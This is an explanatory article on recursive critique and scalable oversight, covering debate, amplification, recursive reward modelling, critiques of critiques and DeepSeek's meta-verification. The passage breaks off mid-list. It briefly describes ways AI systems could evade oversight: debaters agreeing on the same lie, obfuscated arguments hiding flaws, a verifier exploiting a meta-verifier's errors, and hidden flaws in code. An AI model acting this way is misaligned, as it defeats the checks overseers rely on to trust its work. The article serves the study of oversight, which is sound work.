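# Recursive critique: checking annotations that are too hard for one person by judging critiques of critiques

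## Annotation, critique and the limits of a single checker

Recursive critique is a proposed way to check work that is too long or too technical for one person to judge directly. Critics point out flaws in the work, other critics judge those criticisms, and the process repeats until a person can answer the remaining question. The work is mostly the output of AI models, such as proofs, programs, summaries and reports. The proposal matters because human judgements of such work, usually called annotations, are used to train and test nearly every language model.

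### What annotations are for

An annotation is a label, score or comment that someone attaches to a piece of work, such as "answer B is better than answer A" or "line 40 divides by zero".

Annotations are best known for their use in training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps in the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant method for fitting a language model's behaviour to human aims. First, people rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any new output. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The reward model scores far more outputs than people ever read, so a flaw that annotators regularly overlook can go unpenalised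 in all of them.

Annotations also serve as answer keys for benchmarks and as ground truth, the labels against which developers judge other labels. Developers usually validate annotators by comparing their work with these "gold" labels or by measuring how often annotators agree with each other. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if all the annotators miss the same thing. Coyne also distinguishes annotations that give evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, from those that carry authority because the annotators represent the public. Recursive critique fits the factual kind best, because an annotator can be mistaken about a fact and a critic can show the mistake.

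Models now draft many annotations and handle much of the simpler labelling that once took crowds of workers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for directing scarce expert effort to the difficult cases that remain. But checking a drafted label is a different job from writing one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises the worry that people anchor on a plausible suggestion and confirm it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites an experiment in which model-written labels pulled annotators towards the model's choice and made them more confident but no faster.

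### Why one person is not enough

People reading a large program or a long essay will struggle to catch all of its mistakes, as OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) pointed out. Code review is a workplace example. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely used. Among those who answered the questions about problems in review, the shares reporting each problem at least half the time were 47% for changes that were too large, 41% for pressure to review faster, 35% for reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, and 27% for subtly incorrect code. These are self-reports from one firm. In an interview, one developer described an AI-written fix that solved its own problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail,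 which the team noticed only after the code had been merged.

Other tasks need more expertise than one person has. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must determine, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. A tax lawyer and an environmental lawyer could each follow a different part of that work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the extreme case, in which no single expert can verify the whole answer.

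Checkers are also limited by time. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Graduate-level reviewers gave each question one to three reviews, and a second round followed (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*), which is more care than most datasets get. Yet the research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article adds that reviewers spent only a few minutes per question and did not have to check accuracy in full. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later put the error rate at 18%. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *HLE-Verified*) checked the whole exam with domain experts and model cross-checks. They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689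 as uncertain. The defects ranged from wrong answers to missing assumptions and bad notation.

Reviewers also miss mistakes when they are not rushed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorem statements into a formal language and reviewed them by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the team confirmed and fixed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI verifier found a nontrivial mistake that internal review had missed in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, though the main conclusions still held.

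Adding people helps, but nobody can staff a training run with several experts for each annotation. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes its ground truth from two or three mathematicians who refereed each AI-written proof. Merging their reports gave 24 distinct errors across 16 proofs, 13 of which were flawed.

### Scalable oversight and the easier half of the work

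Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues defined it as using limited human oversight well in training. Checking a huge but ordinary codebase is hard in this sense. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues emphasized supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which covers work such as a proof that few living people could follow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which sets out both definitions, finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

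The best-known proposals, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, use models to help people judge models. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that these proposals assume judging the help is easier than judging the original work. Their example is that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. This assumption is a special case of the broader belief that verifying an answer is easier than generating it.

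One of their artificial test tasks shows the asymmetry. A model receives a logical formula made of many clauses and has to set nine variables to true or false so that every clause holds. In their printed sample, the model sets *a* and *f* to false and *g* to true, and the critique identifies a clause that fails, "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*". Anyone can confirm this by looking up the three values. Finding the clause meant going through the formula, and finding a correct assignment could mean trying up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations. But a person still has to go through every clause to confirm that none fails.

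Three papers bear on how far the belief that verification is easier than generation holds outside logic puzzles. *Variation in Verification* (2025) treats verification as often easier and studies how it changes with the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the generating and verifying models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several distinct things. For facts, the gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list, which has little to do with why a proof is easier to follow than to invent. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) separates judging a given answer from listing every acceptable answer, and classes the listing as generation. On that account, a critic who has to find all the flaws in a proof seems to be doing the harder job, generation.

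Saunders and colleagues accept that the assumption sometimes fails. For example, a proposal for dealing with climate change may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change. In that case, the questions broken off from the problem are no simpler than the problem itself.

### From "is it right?" to "is this flaw real?"

Saunders and colleagues worked at OpenAI with models far weaker than today's, and their paper is now useful mostly for its vocabulary. They call the original job whose output needs judging the base task, and they define three further tasks around it. In their example, the base task is to summarize the setting of a short story. The story is about a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, and it ends with the narrator thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve."

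| Task | Given | Output | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | An answer | A medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Does the answer contain a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | A description of a flaw | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |

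A person who skims the story, or has never heard of Minecraft, could easily approve the summary. With the critique, the same person needs to check only the last line, which is the method's appeal. In the experiments, people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. But the material was easy, since the summaries took only about ten minutes to evaluate.

A model may rate an answer as critiqueable, meaning flawed, without producing a critique that a person could check. Similarly, most people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but would struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog.

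The checker, the person whose verdict a scheme finally relies on, now has to judge whether a claimed flaw is real rather than whether an answer is right. Many programmers already do this. In the Newman survey, 89% of those who had encountered AI-written comments on code under review had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

A flaw can be real and still not matter, so a checker does better to ask whether it is both real and serious. In one sample from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised an article on human rights, and the critiques focused on the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". Labellers marked some of these critiques as helpful, but although they were correct, they had no bearing on whether the summary was faithful to the article. *SnapJudge* (2026) tells its model judge not to ask whether a proof has a problem, because "They all do", but to estimate how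 much work a repair would take.

Judging a single critique can also be too hard. Suppose the first critic says the summary omits the video game, and a second replies that "Minecraft" is just the king's surname. The checker can compare the two critiques and decide which is sound. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose this as the first in a series of such steps. They reason that writing a critique is itself a kind of generation, so judging critiques should be easier than writing them. With a long proof, for example, the critics have already picked out the key steps.

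The checker's verdict covers less with each step from judging an answer to judging a critique of it, and then a critique of that critique. The scheme therefore needs a rule for turning the checker's verdict into a verdict on the answer. The simplest rule, which Saunders and colleagues tested in a small version of debate, accepts an answer if and only if the critique of it is not helpful. This rule accepts a bad answer when the critic offers only a bad objection.

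### Following a dispute or dividing the work

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) distinguishes adversarial protocols from methods that split an evaluation into subproblems and recombine the results. The two approaches are easy to confuse because both leave a person with a small question about one part of a larger problem.

If a 256-page report has a mistake on one page, people can find it by following a dispute or by dividing the work. In a dispute, a critic names the half that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, until after eight steps the checker reads one page. To divide the work, someone hands out all 256 pages, collects a verdict on each and combines them. OpenAI's example of dividing the work is judging a book summary, which is much easier for people who have summaries of the chapters.

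Following the dispute takes very little work, but it leaves 255 pages unread, and the result is only as good as the critic's choice of where to look. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* makes a related criticism of debate, which assumes that one of the competing models argues for the correct answer, even though oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. Dividing the work gets every page read, but the labour grows with the report's length, and the method assumes that good pages make a good report. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the scheme as people checking easy subtasks and using those judgements to assess the main task, and says it is unclear whether this works for research tasks without precise standards of success.

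Some tasks cannot be split into parts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* keeps the task whole and divides the supervisors by field, because a specialist who cannot name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) judges it too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for agents in production, which seems fair given how differently the three methods use human effort.

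### Passing flawed work and rejecting sound work

Any of these schemes can pass flawed work or reject sound work. *SnapJudge* includes a small test that shows both errors. A model scored the severity of problems in 17 proofs in which peer reviewers had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. It gave 12 of the flawed proofs and 2 of the sound ones a score of 5 or more out of 10. Rejecting every proof that scored 5 or more would therefore pass 5 flawed proofs and reject 2 sound ones. A higher threshold would reject fewer sound proofs but pass more flawed ones.

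False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rare. At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 proofs were flawed, the judge would catch about 35 of them and flag about 146 of the 950 sound proofs, so roughly four flags in five would be false. The rates come from 30 proofs and could be well off, but false flags can outnumber correct ones for any critic working on mostly good material, which is why somebody has to check the critiques.

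The two errors also differ in how easy they are to find afterwards. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed all 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three proofs were sound. The judge had objected that they left out a case, which a longer human proof covered but the stated theorem did not require. The judge had also classed 371 proofs as free of errors and genuinely different in route from the human proof, and the experts read a random sample of 18 of these. This was a sensible use of expert time, but it meant that a wrongly rejected proof was certain to get a second look, while a wrongly passed proof in that class had about a one in twenty chance.

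The harm from a checker's error depends on what the annotation is for. In training, approving flawed work rewards a model for output that looks good but has errors people miss, which OpenAI's researchers built their critics to prevent. In a benchmark, a wrong answer key causes sound work to be marked wrong. When Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. Critiques can lead a checker to make either error. Saunders and colleagues note as a limitation that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

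## The view that people should judge critiques of critiques

If a misleading critique can fool the checker, the obvious remedy is to criticise the critique. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) reached this idea in *AI safety via debate* by considering how much help people need to supervise a machine. People can demonstrate easy tasks. On harder ones, they can at least recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip. On still harder tasks, a result may have flaws too subtle for people to notice, so another system has to point them out. But people may misjudge those criticisms too, because "flaws could have their own flaws", and so on. The three researchers proposed letting two models argue until a person has enough information to decide.

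### Making each evaluation easier

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds up supervision in stages. People train a first model, A₁, by giving feedback on work they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge A₂'s work, A₂ helps them judge A₃'s, and so on.

One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so people can also judge whether a helper has done one well.

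The scheme works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. It therefore relies on the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike and colleagues noticed that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. They propose also asking for an explanation and judging the explanation.

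Jan Leike, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended the assumption at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One of the essay's examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree on a bad decision. The essay also gives an exception that matters for critics. If reviewers cannot safely run some code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

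Recursion is meant to help with such cases by making the critic's work easier to supervise too. Leike (2024) explained in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one assistant makes a person's evaluation easier, a second can make the first easier to evaluate, and so on. Leike does not expect this to work indefinitely. The aim is for it to work long enough to supervise models that do alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

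In 2018, Leike and colleagues worried about two problems. The first was that if nobody evaluates some aspect of the work, training can push that aspect in any direction. They suggested that one model list the aspects to evaluate and another criticise the list for what it leaves out, which is already a critique of an evaluation. The second was that a helper's small mistakes might cause larger ones in the next model. If researchers could keep such errors within bounds, they could argue that the whole series of models is trustworthy, reasoning from each model to the next as in mathematical induction. Leike and colleagues left open whether the errors can be kept within bounds.

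### Following a dispute to a single step

In the debate game, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues base their argument on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob seems to be winning until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A person who stopped after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason, so the debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that could change the person's mind, even if the person felt certain much earlier.

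The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater who abandons that line loses. Following one line keeps the debate short, and it also works for arguments that are long because each step builds on the one before.

Suppose a model has made a calculation of 1,024 steps, and step 700 is wrong. A critic has found the error and has to show it to a checker who has time to read only one step. The model first gives its result after step 512. The critic accepts it but disputes the final result, so the flaw must be in the second half. The model then gives its result after step 768, which the critic disputes, so the flaw lies between steps 513 and 768. They continue with steps 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After these ten halvings, both sides accept the result of step 699 and disagree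 about step 700. The checker carries out that one step and sees who is right. Because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, a calculation twice as long would need only one more halving.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. There are roughly one trillion numbers up to 40 bits long, and halving that range forty times would leave a single number. The judge would have to check that each pair of partial counts added up to the total claimed, and then test whether the one remaining number was prime.

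*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read in a similar procedure. One side writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step that is wrong. For a computation made of *s* simple logical operations, each with two inputs, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits (yes-or-no values). With 1,024 operations, this is 13 bits: ten to learn which operation the critic has named, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs. The debaters still have to produce the full record, so this saves only the judge's time.

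This procedure protects sound work better than it catches flawed work. If a critic says a sound calculation is wrong, the search ends at a correct step, and a checker who can judge that step will reject the criticism. If the calculation is flawed, catching the flaw depends on the critic knowing where it is. A critic who chose a half at random each time would reach step 700 in one attempt out of 1,024. One who chose correctly 90% of the time, independently at each halving, would reach it in about 35% of attempts. The other attempts would end at a sound step, and the flawed calculation would pass. A critic can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, and in what researchers call an obfuscated argument, even a capable critic cannot locate the flaw.

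The checker must also be able to judge the step where the dispute ends. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The dispute might end at an inference like this: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. Someone who knew none of these terms could still see that the conclusion follows. The critic must also say in advance where the *first* mistake is, and so cannot avoid losing by rejecting one premise after another. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this example unsettling, and left experiments to show whether people can judge such steps reliably.

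Their own experiment was much simpler, but it showed the value of making debaters commit to an answer. Two programs, one of which had to lie, argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. Given six random pixels instead, it identified 59.4% of the digits. The honest program won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

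### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to estimate how many more problems a judge could decide with the help of debate. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which problems *H* could decide with help from debaters who had unlimited computing power and played optimally.

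In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What *H* receives | Formula | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question *q* | *H*(*q*) | P | Is this number prime? |
| An answer *x* as well | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Does this map have a round trip that visits every town exactly once? |
| An answer and a critique *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Is there a move that wins against every possible single reply? |
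| Many alternating statements | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win at Go, with a limit on turns? |

*H* can check the round trip from an answer alone. Finding a route may take enormous effort, but once a model supplies one, *H* only has to follow it and tick off the towns. The game in the third row is harder to check because *H* would have to try every reply to be sure that a move wins. A critic can do that search instead. If any reply defeats the move, a perfect critic finds it, and *H* only has to check that one reply. A critique adds a "for every" to the "there is" of the answer, and a reply to the critique adds another "there is". Complexity theorists call these switches alternations.

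Debate can solve any problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Leike and colleagues applied the analogy to recursive reward modelling, in which each extra level of helpers adds an alternation.

The analogy idealises almost everyone involved. In it, *H* never makes a mistake, but people do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as the definition of what is correct. It replaces this with two error rates, which measure how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

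The PSPACE result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the first assumption, with protocols that give the side arguing for the correct answer the advantage even when its own running time is limited. The result doesn't show how trained models would play, since they have to learn to play well. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it.

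Halving also assumes that each step has one correct result. In a simulation that involves chance, a liar could choose the random events. For example, a coin almost never lands heads 100 times in a row, but no single toss in a record of such a run looks wrong. Irving and colleagues raised this problem and had no natural solution for it. They described the complexity results as "analogies only", meant to show that human supervision need not limit what models can safely learn to do.

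The analogy also supports critiques of critiques less than it may seem to. Extra rounds let *H* decide harder problems because the debaters do more of the searching. *H*'s task does not get easier with each round, and if anything *H* has more statements to read. The analogy therefore does not show that people find each level of critique easier than the last.

### From C¹ to Cⁿ

Wen and colleagues argue that people should judge critiques of critiques. In their protocol, two people or models first respond to the same question separately. Two critics then each read both responses, compare them and give their own answer. A second-order critic reads the two responses and the two critiques, and higher-order critics follow the same pattern.

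In their notation, *Q* is the question, *T* is a written line of reasoning and *A* is an answer. Subscripts distinguish the two writers at a level. The last column gives everyone's total work, in units of the effort of writing one response.

| Level | Input and output | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Response | *R*(*Q*) → (*T*⁰, *A*⁰) | 1 |
| Critique | *C*¹(*Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂) → (*T*¹, *A*¹) | about 3 |
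| Critique of critique | *C*²(*Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂, *C*¹₁, *C*¹₂) → (*T*², *A*²) | about 5 |
| Third-order critique | *C*³(*Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂, *C*¹₁, *C*¹₂, *C*²₁, *C*²₂) → (*T*³, *A*³) | about 7 |

*C*ⁿ takes about as much effort as writing 2*n* + 1 responses. Each new level adds only two to the total because both writers at a level read the same pair of texts from the level below. If every critic needed a separate pair, the totals for *n* = 1, 2 and 3 would be 3, 7 and 15. This assumes that writing a critique takes about as much effort as writing a response.

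Wen and colleagues counted effort to make fair comparisons. The seven units needed for a third-order critique could instead go toward seven separate responses and a majority vote, two responses and a vote among five critics, or two responses, two critiques and a vote among three second-order critics. A third-order critique is worthwhile only if it does better than these alternatives. The researchers also compared each critic with a tally of all the answers from the levels below, to see whether the critic added anything.

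One of their sample questions concerns a passage about traditional crafts and asks which of four options does not reflect the value of passing them on. The first response chooses farm tools. The second chooses pottery made for medical use, because the passage mentions only pots for everyday living. Both critics side with the second response. A second-order critic agrees, but thinks one of them gave a poor reason for rejecting the farm tools. By this stage the main question is whether the passage mentions medical pottery, which the reader can look up.

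Every level produces an answer to the original question, so the protocol needs no separate rule for turning a verdict on a critique into a verdict on a response. But this makes it harder to tell whether the last reader, who sees the question, two responses and two critiques, is judging the critiques or solving the question again with the responses and critiques as hints.

The protocol also gives the final reader more to read. A third-order critic has six texts to consider, whereas halving reduces a long argument to one step. Wen and colleagues suggest three mechanisms that could still make the task easier. Higher levels may shift people's attention from specific details to more abstract principles of evaluation. The lower-level critiques may give the reader a structure to start from. And people are often better at comparing two things than at judging one on its own.

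Wen and colleagues offer these as likely explanations for their encouraging results with people, but did not test them separately. Comparison could explain why a critique is easier than a response, but first-order critics already compare two texts, so it does not explain why second-order critique would be easier still. Structure helps if the earlier critics looked in the right places, but could mislead the reader otherwise. The shift towards abstract principles is the opposite of what happens in debate, where the argument moves from a broad claim to one small fact. This shift seems better suited to weighing interpretations of a passage than to finding a wrong sign in a long calculation.

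### How debate, amplification and reward modelling differ

In debate, the judge has to pick a winner even if both sides are wrong. Wen and colleagues let a critic accept both texts, or reject both and argue for another answer. This helps when two models make the same mistake and the critic can spot it. But debate is a zero-sum game, which gives each debater a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues warned that rewarding both sides for seeming honest could lead them to agree on the same lie. Anyone who used critiques of critiques to train models would need another way to give them an incentive to expose each other's errors.

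Irving and colleagues also considered a version of debate with new debaters at every step, which is closer to the chain of critics. A new debater has no reason to defend an earlier debater's falsehood. The drawback is that the judge must assess individual statements in the middle of an argument, which can be harder than judging the end result. In Go, for example, an amateur can count the final score but may not know which moves were mistakes.

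Iterated amplification divides the work instead of following a dispute. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who splits a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of a model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the person uses copies of the improved model on harder questions. For example, someone could answer a question about the biggest risks in a hundred-page design document without reading all of it.

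Amplification needs answers to all the subquestions. If it repeatedly split the 1,024-step calculation in half, the full tree would contain 2,047 questions, counting the original, while the critic in a dispute follows a path through only ten splits. The person does not have to work through the whole tree, because each round of training splits questions only once and leaves the parts to the model. Christiano and colleagues say the main difference is that in amplification a separate copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answers come from a debater with a position to defend.

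One experiment tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned nearly as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. But a fixed program, rather than a person, broke the tasks into smaller parts, so the experiment gave no evidence that people can divide up real problems.

Recursive reward modelling requires human judgment at more stages than Wen and colleagues' protocol, in which a person can leave all the lower levels to models and judge only the last pair of critiques. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, people evaluate each kind of assistance separately, then use it to evaluate the harder task. Saunders and colleagues had the same approach in mind when they suggested training "critiquers of critiquers" as a next step. This approach takes more human effort, but it gives people a chance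 to correct a bad critic before other critics depend on it.

### Accepting answers that survive criticism

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the view in which people check claimed errors without certifying that an answer is right. In its test, models write hard mathematical questions and criticise one another's answers. A critic must supply a "witness", meaning evidence of an error that someone can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A witness might be a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra.

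The critic and the defender may then debate the claim before a panel of other models votes on it. If the vote is not unanimous, people act as "bounded verifiers" and rule on that claim alone. For example, they might decide whether a counterexample refutes a lemma without following the other 50 pages of the proof.

Critics can also object that an answer is too obscure to check in the time available, because it skips a major step or uses an undefined symbol. If the judges uphold the objection, the answer fails even if it is correct. The answer's author is therefore responsible for making the work checkable, which partly helps a critic who suspects a flaw but cannot locate it. It helps less when every step of an argument looks clear and complete.

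Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting guarantee is limited. If the verifier is reliable, an upheld witness shows that an answer is wrong. But an answer that survives has only withstood particular critics with a particular budget, and better critics might still refute it. The researchers recommend the method for fields such as mathematics and programming, where critics can usually point to something specific that shows a mistake, and consider it a poor fit for matters of taste.

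## The view that models should check the critiques and people should audit them

Marro and colleagues bring in people whenever a panel of models disagrees about a claimed error. But during training, models can claim far more errors than people have time to rule on. Under a rival view, models would make most of these rulings, while people grade examples, settle doubtful cases and audit some of the rest.

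The models' part of this work is meta-verification, a critique of a critique in which a model checks whether the flaws a verifier reports are real and justify its verdict. Later papers trace the method to DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing and proof-checking model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025.

### Full marks for an invented flaw

Developers often train models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. That doesn't work for proofs, because many theorems have no final answer and bad reasoning can still reach a correct result. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or serious gap scores 0. The researchers collected 17,503 competition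 problems, generated proofs with an earlier model, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs.

If the mathematicians gave a proof the score *s* and the verifier gave it *s*′, the verifier earned:

score reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A format reward, which was 1 if the response followed the required layout and 0 if not, multiplied this figure.

The formula doesn't account for the verifier's reasons. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits the case *n* = 0. A verifier that misses this gap, reports a division by zero that isn't there, and gives the proof 0.5 still earns the full reward.

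Models often reach the right verdict without the right reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting was credited with rejecting 73.3% of the invalid proofs when only the verdict counted, and 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. The average drop across the models was 12.3 percentage points.

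### Grading the analysis

Shao and colleagues fixed the reward in three steps. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades and explain them. Finally, they retrained the verifier with the meta-verifier's grade as an extra factor:

verifier's reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verification reward

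The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, but doesn't have to solve the problem. It mainly decides whether each reported flaw exists and whether the analysis describes it accurately. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported flaws are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If every reported flaw is real, the analysis gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit its findings.

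The table applies these rules to the proof with the missing case, which the mathematicians scored 0.5. It assumes that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and the format is correct.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Score reward | Meta-verification reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports only an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the missing case and an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
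| Reports no flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows the instructions, under which an analysis that reports no flaws counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore penalises the verifier for inventing flaws but not for missing them. Only the mathematicians' score penalises the verifier for missing the gap.

After the change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier rated that quality, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain could come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. Experts' grades for the new analyses would have been a better test.

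Kong and colleagues compared a verifier rewarded only for correct verdicts with one also rewarded for good explanations. On 94 proofs outside the training data, the second verifier rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, up from 67.3% for the first, and accepted valid ones at nearly the same rate. This supports the idea that grading explanations can improve verdicts too, although the difference amounts to fewer than five proofs.

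Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier also had an easier task than DeepSeek's. It compared each explanation with an expert's written analysis of the same proof, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's had no such analysis to use when deciding whether a flaw was real. The high agreement therefore supports Kong and colleagues' measurements, but is only weak evidence of how well a model can judge flaws in a proof that no expert has read.

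For images, researchers can replace the meta-verifier with a simple rule. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the verifier draws a box around the part of an image that is wrong. A program divides the area that this box shares with a reference box by the total area the two cover. If two equal squares overlap by half, the result is one third. Training with this rule worked about as well as training with a model that compared written explanations. On a benchmark of visual checking, one verifier scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with explanations, up from 0.650. Persuasive wording cannot change the overlap score, but someone still has to supply the reference boxes.

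Zhang and colleagues also found a drawback in multiplying the rewards. In their task the verdict is either true or false, so a wrong verdict reduces the whole reward to zero and the verifier learns nothing about its explanation. If its verdicts are right 30% of the time, the training signal for explanations has at most 30% of its usual strength. Treating verdicts and explanations as separate training tasks gave better results. DeepSeek's version has less of this problem because a score that is off by half a point still earns some reward.

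Shao and colleagues used the same checks to train the proof writer to assess its own work. It had to attach an analysis to each proof, and if the format was correct, its reward was 0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of the self-analysis. The self-analysis earned credit for predicting the verifier's score and for reporting real flaws. A proof that scored 0 could therefore still earn 0.24 if the analysis described its flaws accurately, but it earned nothing if the analysis claimed the proof was perfect.

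With extensive search, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results are good outside evidence for the system as a whole. But Shao and colleagues don't report results for a matching system trained without meta-verification, so it is unclear how much meta-verification contributed.

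### Labelling proofs without people

As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples to keep up. At first the researchers showed human annotators several of the verifier's analyses for each proof, so that people could check the flaws it listed instead of searching for them. They concluded that this checking was easier than finding flaws from scratch and that models could learn it from fewer examples. They then automated it:

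1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
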